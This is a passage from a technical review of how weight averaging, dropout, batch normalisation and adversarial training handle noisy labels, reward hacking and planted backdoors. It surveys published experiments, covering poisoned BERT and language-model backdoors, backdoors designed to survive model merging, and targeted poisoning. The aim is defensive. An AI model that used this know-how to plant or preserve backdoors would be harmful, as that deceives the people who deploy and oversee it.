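| Training pairs with swapped labels, scored against the false label | 45–49% | Much lower |
| Training pairs with correct labels | 89.4–90.2% | Slightly lower |
| Validation pairs from the same source | 76.6–77.8% | Equal or slightly higher |
| Summaries written by other models (out of distribution) | 70.8–71.6% | Higher |

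The ranges cover the single models and both ways of combining them. Over many pairs of models, the weight average matched up to about six percentage points fewer of the swapped labels than the ensemble. On the other data, the differences were mostly within a point or two. With only two possible answers, a model that doesn't repeat a false label must give the true one, so less memorisation means more recovery.

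The averaged models still memorised many of the swapped labels. A model that ignored the swapped labels and was right 77% of the time would match about 23% of them by accident, but in every pair that Ramé and colleagues charted, the average matched roughly a third or more. Similar models trained on unswapped labels scored about 76% on the out-of-distribution summaries, so the swapped labels lowered accuracy by around five points, and averaging the main pair recovered less than one of those points. Ramé and colleagues measured memorisation only for averages of two models, so averages of six or ten may memorise less.

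The effect seems selective, since the fit to false labels fell much more than the fit to correct ones. But Ramé and colleagues didn't compare the averaged model with an earlier checkpoint from a single run, which might show the same pattern.

Averaging two checkpoints from a single run, taken at 8,000 and 10,000 steps with unswapped labels, helped less than averaging two separate runs. Early checkpoints were less accurate, and late ones were too similar to each other. Fine-tuning a reward model is also much gentler than the training at high learning rates in which averaging within one run helped image networks.

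An ordinary reward model may need less protection than this experiment suggests. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a single model on data with 25% random label errors, and the model's benchmark scores were still competitive with those of a model trained without the errors. This is another reason to train a control model without any defence first.

### Why weight averaging could forget more than an ensemble

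Ramé and colleagues explain the difference with a two-layer model. The first layer detects features and the second turns them into a score. Each run either learns feature j or doesn't, and pⱼ is the share of runs that learn it. A run that learns the feature detects it with strength 1 and gives it full weight sⱼ in the score.

In a prediction ensemble of many runs, a share pⱼ of the members add sⱼ to the score and the others add nothing, so the feature's average contribution is pⱼsⱼ. Averaging the weights shrinks the feature twice. The averaged first layer detects it with strength pⱼ, and the averaged second layer multiplies that by pⱼsⱼ. If y is +1 or −1 for the two possible labels, the scores are

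ensemble: y · Σ pⱼsⱼ

weight average: y · Σ pⱼ²sⱼ.

A feature learned in 30% of runs therefore keeps 0.3 of its weight in the ensemble and 0.09 in the weight average. If one of only two runs has learned the feature, the figures are 0.5 and 0.25.

The difference between an ensemble and a weight average can decide whether the combined model repeats a false label. Suppose the features pointing to the true label have a total weight of 1, and 90% of runs learn them. Peculiarities of one mislabelled example have a weight of 4 towards the false label, and 30% of runs learn those. The ensemble's score is 0.9 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.3, so it gives the false label. The weight average's score is 0.9² × 1 − 0.3² × 4 = 0.45, so it gives the true label.

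Averaging the weights doesn't reduce an error that every run learns, because p = 1 and 1² = 1. It can even increase the error's relative influence by shrinking true features that some runs missed. If 80% of runs learn a true feature with a weight of 1.5, and every run learns an error with a weight of 1 in the opposite direction, the ensemble's output is 0.8 × 1.5 − 1 = 0.2, which is correct. The weight-averaged model's output is 0.8² × 1.5 − 1 = −0.04, which is wrong. Averaging also shrinks rare but valid features that only a few runs learn, just as it shrinks memorised labels.

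The derivation assumes features that don't overlap, inputs with very little noise, unlimited training data and unlimited runs. It also assumes that each run either detects a feature fully or misses it completely. Its data contain no wrong labels, so the link between rarely learned features and memorisation is an interpretation that the mathematics doesn't prove. Ramé and colleagues add that with L layers the factor would be pᴸ, which would make the effect much stronger.

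The effect is probably weaker in practice. When two sets of weights are close together, as fine-tuned weights usually are, the average and the ensemble give almost the same output. If the runs differ only in their last layer, the two outputs are exactly equal and the factor is p for both. The small gaps in accuracy are more consistent with this than with a full drop from 0.3 to 0.09.

### Errors that all the runs share

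Ramé and colleagues give reliance on length as an example of a shared error. If every reward model scores summaries mainly by their length, the averaged model will probably do the same.

Label noise can push reward models towards this error. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports training reward models on preferences with up to half the labels swapped at random. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped, though the two figures seem to use different measures of correlation. Swapping half the labels leaves no information about which answer is better, but the scores still followed length. If separately trained models learn to score by length in this way, averaging them won't remove the error.

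Weight averaging needs models with a shared starting point, which makes this worse. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites earlier work in which prediction ensembles of separately pretrained reward models were more robust than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning. Weight averaging can't combine models with different pretraining or designs, as a prediction ensemble can, so it is limited to models that are more likely to make the same mistakes.

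### Using the averaged reward model

Ramé and colleagues also used their reward models to improve summaries. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N summaries and the reward model picks one. An average of six reward models picked summaries that beat randomly chosen ones up to 92.5% of the time, and no other method they tried did better. They then trained language models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores. The model trained with the average of six won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model.

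The headline 79.4% win rate comes from labels without the added swaps. With 25% of labels swapped, a larger reward model used as a check also gave higher scores to language models trained with averaged reward models than to those trained with single reward models or an ensemble. This supports the method for noisy labels, but there is no comparable win rate from reinforcement learning with swapped labels.

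Two details make the results look somewhat better than they are. The prediction ensemble had only two members, to save computing, so it is fairer to compare it with an average of two models. That average also beat the ensemble, but by less than the average of six did. The win rates also come from the same large model that supplied the training preferences, so a summary that exploited that model's biases would not score lower for it.

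Later results are mixed. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training with eight random seeds, collecting new preferences and training a new reward model in each round. It worked about equally well to average the weights of the reward models so far, to average their predictions, or to use only the newest one. Training one reward model on the preferences from every round worked better.

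Wolf and colleagues did not directly replicate the work of Ramé and colleagues. They averaged models trained on answers from different stages of the language model, whereas Ramé and colleagues averaged models trained on the same data. Wolf and colleagues also used much smaller models with a randomly initialised scoring layer, and added no label errors. Their result still suggests that when several batches of preferences are all trustworthy, pooling them works better than averaging separately trained models.

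Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, compared their own method for countering reward hacking with several others, including weight averaging. They trained Llama3-8B with each method and asked GPT-4 to compare the answers. The table shows how often their method won, so a lower figure means the other method did better.

| Rival's reward | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | General instructions | Summaries |
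|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 76% | 78% | 68% | 66% |
| Ensemble, mean score | 64% | 66% | 57% | 52% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 48% | 63% | 45% | 56% |
| Ensemble, mean with a penalty for disagreement | 59% | 64% | 49% | 40% |
| Weight average | 56% | 57% | 53% | 43% |

Weight averaging did better than a single reward model and the plain ensemble on all four tasks, and it takes no more compute to run than one model. Ensembles that respond to disagreement did better than weight averaging on three of the four. These comparisons are indirect and involve no added label errors, but they suggest that weight averaging is an efficient improvement, though not clearly the best one.

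### Merging backdoored models

Combining the weights of separately fine-tuned models is often called merging, and people sometimes merge downloaded models to combine the models' abilities. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, asked whether merging would also weaken a backdoor. They fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, training a separate model for each of five kinds of trigger and poisoning 20% of the training data. The table gives the attack success rate before and after taking a plain average of the models' weights.

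| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Averaged with one clean model | All five backdoored models averaged | All five and a clean one averaged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| An inserted sentence | 100.0% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| An unusual sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Particular synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
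| Several words linked to one label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

The last column is the baseline, since a clean model sometimes mistakes an altered positive review for a negative one, which the measure counts as a successful attack. The most surprising result is in the fourth column, where averaging five models, all compromised, removed most of the effect of every trigger. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%.

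On three other datasets, the model made by averaging all six had attack success rates of 2.8%, 26.5% and 50.5%, compared with 2.1%, 15.4% and 42.4% for a clean model. The defence therefore usually left some of the backdoor in place. It also worked on larger language models. One model produced a planted text in 98.5% of triggered cases before it was merged with a clean model, and in 2% afterwards.

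Arora and colleagues compared merging with four other defences but not with a prediction ensemble, in which five clean models could also outvote one backdoored model. The experiment therefore shows only that averaging weights takes less compute to run than averaging predictions, not that it is a better defence.

### How dilution works

Let W₀ be the shared pretrained weights and Δᵢ the change that fine-tuning made in model i. The average of n models is

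W = W₀ + (1/n) · Σ Δᵢ.

If one of n averaged models contains a backdoor, the weight change that created it is reduced to 1/n of its original size. The attack success rate doesn't fall in proportion, because the trigger only has to make the attacker's label score higher than the correct one. Suppose the trigger adds 12 points to the attacker's label in the backdoored model, and the correct label normally leads by 5. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the weight change, the trigger adds 6 points in an average of two models, so the attack still succeeds, but only 4 points in an average of three, so it fails.

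*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports this sort of sudden drop in a test of Arora and colleagues' method. Attack success was 91.7% with two models, 87.5% with three, 16.7% with four, 4.2% with five and zero with six or seven. These figures are all multiples of 1/24, so the test may have used very few prompts, but three models were clearly too few to stop this backdoor.

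Attack success after merging also depends on which clean models are used and how long each model trains. Arora and colleagues merged their rare-word model with clean models trained on other kinds of review. Attack success was 78.0% to 99.5% with one clean model, depending on which one they used, 22.3% to 53.8% with two, and 13.1% with three. When the backdoored model had trained for nine epochs and its clean partner for three, attack success after merging was still 67.3%. This is probably because longer training moves the weights further from W₀, so the backdoored model contributes more to an equal average.

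Averaging dilutes a backdoor only if some of the models lack it. If k of the n models contain it, the planted change keeps k/n of its size. In the example above, five compromised models out of ten would leave the trigger with 6 points, the same as one out of two. Arora and colleagues' five backdoored models had the same target label but different triggers, so each backdoor was present in only one model.

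Changing the averaging weights can't help much when every model has its own backdoor, because giving one model less weight gives the others more. *BadJudge* (2025) describes this problem for language models that judge other models' answers, and uses equal weights as the best compromise when merging two poisoned judges.

### Where merging fails as a defence

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, merged one backdoored image classifier with nine clean ones. The attack success rate of a simple backdoor fell to about 0.2%, which shows that dilution can work very well. However, attackers can build backdoors that survive merging. The strongest in this test still succeeded more than 97% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

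Those ten models all did the same task. Merging models for different tasks may be riskier, because the clean models have never trained on the images that the attacker wants misclassified and so may not help the merged model classify them correctly. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) reports a merge of models for six image tasks, with backdoors from two independent attackers. The merged model had an average attack success rate of about 80%, which a purpose-built defence reduced to 7%. Merging downloaded models to combine their skills may therefore not remove their backdoors.

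### When to average several runs

For scattered label errors, averaging takes little extra compute to try if the trainer is already fine-tuning several models to choose a learning rate. The runs must start from the same pretrained model and the same initial output layer, and their settings should differ only moderately. Ramé and colleagues varied the learning rate by a factor of ten and used dropout rates of 0.05 and 0.1. They ranked the models by accuracy and averaged the best ones first, since adding weak models reduced the benefit. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed reward hacking but didn't raise the best result. A trainer with suspect data should rank the models on checked labels, then compare the average with the best single checkpoint on known false labels.

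Averaging runs trained on the same poisoned dataset is unlikely to help against planted examples. Every run trains on the fifty stop signs with the sticker, so every run can learn the backdoor, and p is close to 1. Splitting the data at random into five parts doesn't solve this, since each part would still contain about ten of the fifty images. Splitting it by source could help. If one of five suppliers planted all the images, only one of five models would learn the sticker, and the average would keep a fifth of the planted change. Ramé and colleagues suggest combining reward models trained on data from different groups of labellers, though not as a defence against poisoning, and they didn't test it. Splitting by source also leaves each model with less training data, and averaging would dilute an unusual but valid case that appears in only one supplier's data.

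Merging downloaded models makes most sense when nobody knows which one is compromised. If one is known to be clean, using it alone is safer and may also be more accurate. In Arora and colleagues' test with planted text, the clean language model scored 61.8% on a word-prediction benchmark, the backdoored one 50.0% and the merged one 55.5%.

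## Training on adversarially perturbed inputs

In adversarial training, the trainer perturbs the inputs but keeps their correct labels. This defends against small changes made to inputs when the model is in use, such as faint noise added to a picture of a stop sign so that a classifier mislabels it as a speed limit sign. The trainer knows which inputs are perturbed and recalculates the perturbations as the network changes. By contrast, an attacker who slips perturbed images into a dataset chooses the perturbations before training starts and wants the network to learn from them.

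The experiments below show what BN does with two different kinds of input and how well weight averaging works against a severe form of overfitting. They added no false labels, so they don't test whether a technique resists them.

### A minimum over a maximum

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write the aim as

min over w of Σᵢ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ; w), yᵢ),

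where ℓ is the loss, f(x; w) the output of a network with weights w, and Δ the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. A common rule lets each colour value in an image change by at most ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between dark and bright.

Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random change within the limit.
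2. Compute how the loss changes with each pixel.
3. Move every pixel a small, fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Trim any change larger than ε, and go back to step 2, usually about ten times in all.

The trainer then updates the weights using the perturbed images. With ten attack steps, each update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack.

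For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation can be calculated exactly. It moves each pixel by ε against the sign of its weight wⱼ, which lowers the score by ε · Σ|wⱼ|. Suppose a pattern brightens k pixels by v each, and each pixel has weight w. The pattern adds kwv to the score and the attacker can remove kwε, a fraction ε/v that doesn't depend on k. With ε at about 0.03, the attacker can more than cancel a pattern with v = 0.02, but can remove only 6% of one with v = 0.5. Adversarial training therefore discourages reliance on faint patterns, while dropout discourages reliance on patterns that few features carry, and neither does much to discourage reliance on a large, bright sticker.

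Adversarial training also doesn't correct labels. If an image of a frog is labelled "ship", the inner step searches for the change to the image that makes the network least likely to predict "ship", and the outer step trains the network to predict "ship" anyway. This makes the false label harder to fit, which may be why dropout combined with adversarial training did best in the random-label test by Arpit and colleagues.

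### Clean and perturbed images in one batch

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on clean images, and a mean of 1 and a variance of 4 on perturbed ones. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 2.75. After BN, the clean activations have a mean of −0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.60, and the perturbed ones have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 1.21, so neither group has the intended mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1.

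Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tested how including clean images in adversarial training affected a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They allowed changes of up to 16 brightness steps and tested with a 2,000-step attack that tried to force a randomly chosen wrong class. Robust accuracy was 20.9% when the network was trained on both clean and perturbed images, and 39.2% when it was trained on perturbed images alone.

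They then put the clean images back but gave clean and perturbed images separate BN layers, with all other weights shared. Robust accuracy was 38.3% with the BN layers for perturbed images. Clean accuracy was 79.3% with the layers for clean images, compared with 78.9% for a network trained only on clean images. The damage therefore came from normalising the two kinds of image together, and the clean images did little harm by themselves.

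Mixed statistics are only part of the explanation. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) reports high clean and robust accuracy from networks that shared one set of batch statistics but had a separate scale γ and shift β for each kind of image. The example above suggests why this works, since setting γ to 1.66 and β to 0.5 for the clean images brings them back to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Separate scales and shifts also worked with layer normalisation and group normalisation, which use no batch statistics.

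Changing only the BN layers of a trained network isn't enough to make it robust. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training* (2022), an ordinary network had an error of 4.1% on clean images and 99.8% under attack. Updating its BN statistics and training only its BN parameters on perturbed images lowered the error under attack to 85.3% but raised the clean error to nearly the same level.

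### Using perturbed images to improve ordinary accuracy

AdvProp, the method in Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, uses separate BN layers for a different purpose, treating perturbed images as extra training data. It gives these images auxiliary BN layers, which it discards after training. This raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. Accuracy rose more on harder test images, by 7.0 points on unusual photographs and 4.8 points on images without their normal textures. An index of errors on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged images fell by 6.5 points.

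Smaller networks gained less on ImageNet, at most 0.4 points for those below EfficientNet-B4. However, *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that a reimplementation of the method improved a 50-layer ResNet by 0.8 points. The finished model has no strong defence against attack because it keeps only the BN layers used for clean images.

Xie, Tan and colleagues suggest using a separate set of BN layers for each source of training data. Someone who distrusts the images from one hospital's scanner could give them their own set, so that they wouldn't distort the statistics for the other images. This could protect only the normalisation, because the shared weights would still learn from the suspect images and any false labels.

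### Training without batch normalisation

Separate BN layers create a problem when the model is in use, because nobody knows whether a new image has been attacked. The layers for clean images give poor robustness, and the layers for perturbed images give poor clean accuracy.

*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) removes batch normalisation (BN) by using a ResNet that standardises its weights instead of its activations. With a 50-layer network on ImageNet and perturbations limited to 8 brightness steps, ordinary adversarial training with BN reached 59.28% clean accuracy and 13.57% robust accuracy. The version without BN reached 74.06% and 23.56%, and its clean accuracy was two points below that of non-adversarial training. It also beat a network with separate BN layers by 12 points under one strong attack, with slightly better clean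 accuracy.

These figures aren't comparable with Xie and Yuille's because the attacks differ. The gain can't be attributed to removing BN alone, since the new network also standardises its weights. Replacing BN with instance normalisation, which uses each image's own statistics, helped only a little.

### Batch normalisation makes ordinary networks easier to attack

BN can make a network more vulnerable to perturbed inputs even when all its training images are clean. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained networks on clean images with and without BN, then tested them on perturbed images. They also compared pretrained ImageNet models. The table shows accuracy without BN, then with it.

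| Test images and network | Clean | Random noise | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), VGG8 | 92.6% → 94.5% | 83.6% → 78.1% | 27.1% → 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | 87.9% → 88.7% | 79% → 73% | 52.9% → 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 94.6% → 95.9% | 69% → 58% | 20.3% → 14.9% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 (top five guesses) | 90.4% → 91.5% | 60.7% → 65.4% | 32.8% → 22.0% |

BN improved clean accuracy and reduced accuracy under attack in every row, so a trainer who looks only at clean accuracy would miss the harm. Its effect on accuracy under random noise was less consistent, as it helped the ImageNet model. Training the BN networks at a higher learning rate didn't recover the lost robustness.

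Galloway and colleagues think BN discards information about distances between inputs and may encourage networks to rely on superficial textures. The idea about textures fits the finding by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues that BN favours features that rarely vary.

*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) attributes batch normalisation's vulnerability to attack to the stored averages, which come from clean images and don't fit attacked ones. On MNIST, accuracy under one attack rose from 7% to 69% when the network used statistics from the test batch instead. If the attack was designed for a network with stored averages, part of that rise may be due to the mismatch between the attack and the changed network. Batch statistics are also of little use when images arrive one at a time.

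### Robustness that fades during training

Ordinary image networks usually keep improving on clean test data, or at least don't get much worse, when they are trained for longer. Rice and colleagues found that this doesn't hold for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, test error under attack fell to 43.2% shortly after the learning rate was first cut at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of the run, even though the network kept getting better at resisting attacks on its training images. They call this robust overfitting.

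The overfitting also occurred on house numbers, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In one ImageNet run, the error under attack rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Wider networks did better overall but still overfitted. Networks whose learning rate fell gradually also overfitted. The timing of the overfitting resembles what Morales-Brotons and colleagues saw with human label errors, which networks memorised as the learning rate fell.

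Adversarial training may have a closer link to label noise. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, point out that a perturbed image keeps the original's label, even though the perturbation can change how well that label describes the image. If a blurry picture looks 80% like a cat and 20% like a dog, a perturbation towards "dog" might make it 60% and 40%, but the training label is still "cat". On this account, adversarial training creates some label noise even when every recorded label is right, and a network that fits those labels exactly is partly fitting noise.

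Rice and colleagues tested several common remedies with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They tuned the strength of each and recorded both the lowest error under attack during the run and the average over the last five epochs.

| Method | Lowest error | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on 1,000 held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Penalty on the absolute size of weights (ℓ1) | 48.6% | 53.0% |
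| Weight decay (ℓ2) | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (blanking out a patch of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and labels) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra images, labelled by a classifier | 40.2% | 47.1% |

For early stopping, the last column gives the error of the chosen checkpoint. None of the other methods beat early stopping when they were trained to the end. Even at their best checkpoints, weight decay and mixup beat it by less than half a point, and only the extra images made a large difference. Error with the extra images varied a lot between late epochs, so that method needed early stopping too. The comparison doesn't include dropout, so it doesn't show whether dropout prevents robust overfitting.

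### Averaging the weights

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) added an EMA of the weights to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose by 1.41 points without extra data and by 0.73 points with 500,000 extra images. The averaged model's robust accuracy also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point mattered less.

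In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (2021), Chen, Zhang and colleagues combined SWA with self-distillation, which trains a network on the softer predictions of an earlier one. Across several datasets and attacks, the combination raised robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points and clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68. SWA's benefit depends on its settings. Dong and colleagues found that a similar combination no longer consistently prevented robust overfitting when they changed the epoch at which averaging began or how quickly old weights lost influence on the average.

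As with noisy labels, an EMA can still overfit late in a run. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues therefore looked for ways to keep individual checkpoints good for longer. CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another, worked best. The table shows robust accuracy for a wide 28-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with early stopping in every case.

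| Changes to the training images | Without EMA | With EMA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Random shifts (padding and cropping) | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | About 52.5% | 57.50% |

Without weight averaging, CutMix did slightly worse than shifts, but with averaging it did three points better. Choosing between them by their results before averaging would have meant rejecting the better method, as with the learning-rate schedules in Ranjan and colleagues' experiments. A larger network with both CutMix and EMA reached 60.07%.

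Rebuffi and colleagues explain that averaging works best when checkpoints are equally accurate but make different mistakes. They compared three checkpoints from a CutMix run on 10,000 test images. The checkpoints were about equally accurate, but on average each made 888 errors that neither of the others made. The first row of the table fits this explanation less well, because networks trained on unaltered images should overfit most, yet averaging helped them more than any others.

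The best averaging window also depended on the data augmentation. With CutMix, a longer window always helped. With random shifts, the best decay was 0.9925, which covers about 133 updates, or a little over one epoch at a batch size of 512. Longer windows included too many poor checkpoints.

Small differences between papers' results on this subject call for caution. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* compares the settings in two influential implementations, including the weight decay and whether BN uses batch or stored statistics while the perturbations are being calculated. Together, such settings can change robust accuracy by about five points, which is more than most of the gains from weight averaging.

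### Current recipes

More data has since made robust overfitting less of a problem. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) added 20 million artificial images to CIFAR-10, which moved the best checkpoints from epochs 86 and 88 of 400 to the end of training, and early stopping hardly mattered. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes how robustness on CIFAR-10 rises with network size, dataset size and the quality of the artificial images. It also cites a projected ceiling of about 90%, due partly to some perturbed images that also fool people.

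*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can fit its training set robustly without harming generalisation, provided that the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbations are small enough.

Weight averaging is still in use, but its benefits depend on how the network is trained. *Generalist++* (2025) reports that averaging often fails to improve both clean and robust accuracy when one network trains for both. It instead trains a separate learner for each goal and averages each learner's weights over time. Averaging the weights of only one learner gave uneven gains in clean and robust accuracy.

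Fast adversarial training replaces the ten attack steps with one. It needs much less computation, but the network can suddenly lose nearly all its robustness to stronger attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Weight decay doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), networks trained with an ℓ2 penalty still lost their robustness late in training, and limiting the size of the weights helped only partly.

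Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the failure in an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, saving the ordinary weights and their EMA every 100 batches. Between two checkpoints, the ordinary network's accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The EMA's accuracy under the same attack stayed between 44% and 46%. Its decay of 0.9995, the standard value in the benchmark Pan used, averages over about 2,000 updates. The effect appeared only when Pan recomputed the BN statistics before each test.

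Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the failed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% or more of the robustness. Minimising the loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back. Pan's remedy is to measure robust accuracy on held-out images after each epoch and, if it has dropped too far, replace the current weights with their exponential moving average.

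On CIFAR-10, Pan's training method collapsed in half of its runs without this reset and in none with it. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, its accuracy was 50.45% on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result is 0.51 points above the best earlier fast method and 0.25 points above the multi-step reference method, with about half the computation of the multi-step method.

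The reset failed with the simplest kind of single-step training, where the average eventually drifts as well. Constantly pulling the weights towards their average ruined training. Morales-Brotons and colleagues also found no benefit from regularly restarting ordinary training from the EMA. Replacing the weights seems useful mainly for rescuing a failing run.

The early gains from averaging have therefore held up best where robustness is unstable. There is less evidence for runs with very large datasets. Gowal and colleagues' gain halved when they added half a million images, and the recent work on millions of artificial images doesn't isolate the effect of an EMA.

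### Monitoring a robust run

Anyone who needs robustness but doubts the labels should check them first, because adversarial training reinforces wrong labels as strongly as right ones. It is then worth measuring accuracy under a ten-step attack after each epoch, on about 1,000 held-out images, for both the ordinary weights and several EMAs with recomputed BN statistics. At 50% accuracy, the standard error with 1,000 images is about 1.6 points, so a one-point drop is not a reason to stop or reset.

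The attack used to test a network must be strong enough to reveal its weaknesses. During the collapse that Pan studied, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while a ten-step attack was defeating the network. Xie and Yuille's networks with shared BN also kept losing accuracy as the attacker took more steps, up to 2,000. A final test should therefore increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, and include AutoAttack.

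## Testing against deliberately planted examples

Dropout, weight decay and averaging resist wrong labels mainly by favouring patterns that many examples support. An attacker can choose errors that are consistent with one another, giving a false pattern as much support as many true ones have. Good results on scattered label noise are therefore weak evidence of protection against planted examples, which need separate tests.

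### Why a consistent pattern survives

Suppose fifty images of stop signs each contain a sticker and are labelled "speed limit". In the linear model from the section on dropout, a feature found in m images closes m/(m + c) of the gap to its label under weight decay. For the sticker, this is 83% if c = 10. Dropout favours redundant patterns, such as a sticker that covers many pixels. Averaging can't remove what every checkpoint or run learns from the same fifty images.

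The clean data don't contradict the sticker either. A frog labelled "ship" conflicts with thousands of frogs labelled "frog", but no clean image shows a sticker on a sign labelled "stop". Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, measured this difference on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. They overlaid coats on 100 pictures of dresses, kept the label "dress", and found that the gradients from these images tended to point against those from clean images. They then put a white square in the corner of 1% of the images and labelled those "coat". The gradients from these images were much larger than the clean ones early in retraining, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the end. The network had learned the square as a new feature with little damage to what it had already learned.

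### Dropout and weight decay against a targeted attack

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, tested dropout directly. They trained a two-layer network on MNIST and attacked it one test image at a time. For each image, they added b copies to the training data, labelled with the class the network ranked second, where b is the attacker's budget. They then measured how often the network still classified the attacked images correctly with dropout, with an L2 penalty (the usual form of weight decay) and with neither.

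Both regularisers improved accuracy when there was no attack (b = 0), but under attack both made the network less accurate than the plain one. Someone who chose the dropout rate by accuracy without an attack would therefore have chosen a more vulnerable model.

The regularisers failed to help because the b copies count b times in the loss and share every pixel. By the formula above, the false label gets 50% of the way with ten copies and 91% with a hundred, and the shared pixels give the false pattern plenty of redundancy. Neither fact explains why the regularisers did harm. Gao and colleagues suggest that models with low training error are easier to attack because they also fit the planted copies closely, but dropout and L2 penalties normally loosen the fit. Perhaps the regularised networks were less confident about the true label, so less influence from the copies was enough to change their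 predictions.

The experiment used one small network and one easy dataset, and a search for duplicate images would expose the attack. It is still a direct counterexample to the idea that anything that reduces overfitting also protects against poisoning.

A simpler classifier, the nearest-neighbour method, did better. It stores the training set and labels a new image by a vote among the K most similar stored images. If the true label leads by 20 votes, an attacker has to replace at least ten of those neighbours to change the result. With a large K, the method kept about 80% accuracy when the attacker could replace 100 of the 60,000 training images for each target, though its accuracy without an attack was slightly lower.

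Gao and colleagues also prove that targeted attacks can be far more damaging than general ones. If an attacker controls 0.1% of the data and wants to raise the overall error, some learning algorithms can keep that error to roughly 0.1%. But for some data distributions, an attacker who knows the test input in advance can make almost any accurate learning algorithm fail on almost any single input. The proof uses a worst-case distribution, so it doesn't predict the error on real photographs, but it does show that a small share of planted data doesn't guarantee a small risk to a particular input.

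### When stronger regularisation helps

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, reached a more favourable conclusion about L2 penalties. They studied indiscriminate attacks, which try to raise the error on everything. Earlier tests had fixed the strength of the penalty, λ, and then added more and more planted points. A real trainer would probably tune λ again after the data changed, so Carnerero-Cano and colleagues included that step:

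min over λ, max over D′ of L(V, w*),

where D′ is the set of planted points, V a small validation set that the trainer trusts, L the loss, and w* the weights that result from training on the poisoned data with penalty λ. The attacker knows everything about the system, including V, and chooses D′ to make the validation loss as high as possible. The trainer chooses λ to make it as low as possible.

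Under these conditions the penalty prevented some of the damage, and the best λ rose with the share of planted points. Tests with a fixed λ had made the classifiers look more fragile than they were.

The two results are compatible because only the indiscriminate attack shows up clearly in validation error. It raises the error on trusted examples, so a trainer who tunes λ on those examples will regularise more. Gao and colleagues' attack changes the answer on one image that the trainer has no reason to check, and a backdoor barely affects ordinary validation images, so neither would lead the trainer to raise λ. The L2 result therefore supports retuning regularisation when someone may be trying to degrade a model generally, but not relying on it against a hidden trigger. The result also depends on trusted validation data and applies only to L2 penalties, not dropout.

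### When an apparent defence is only a weak test

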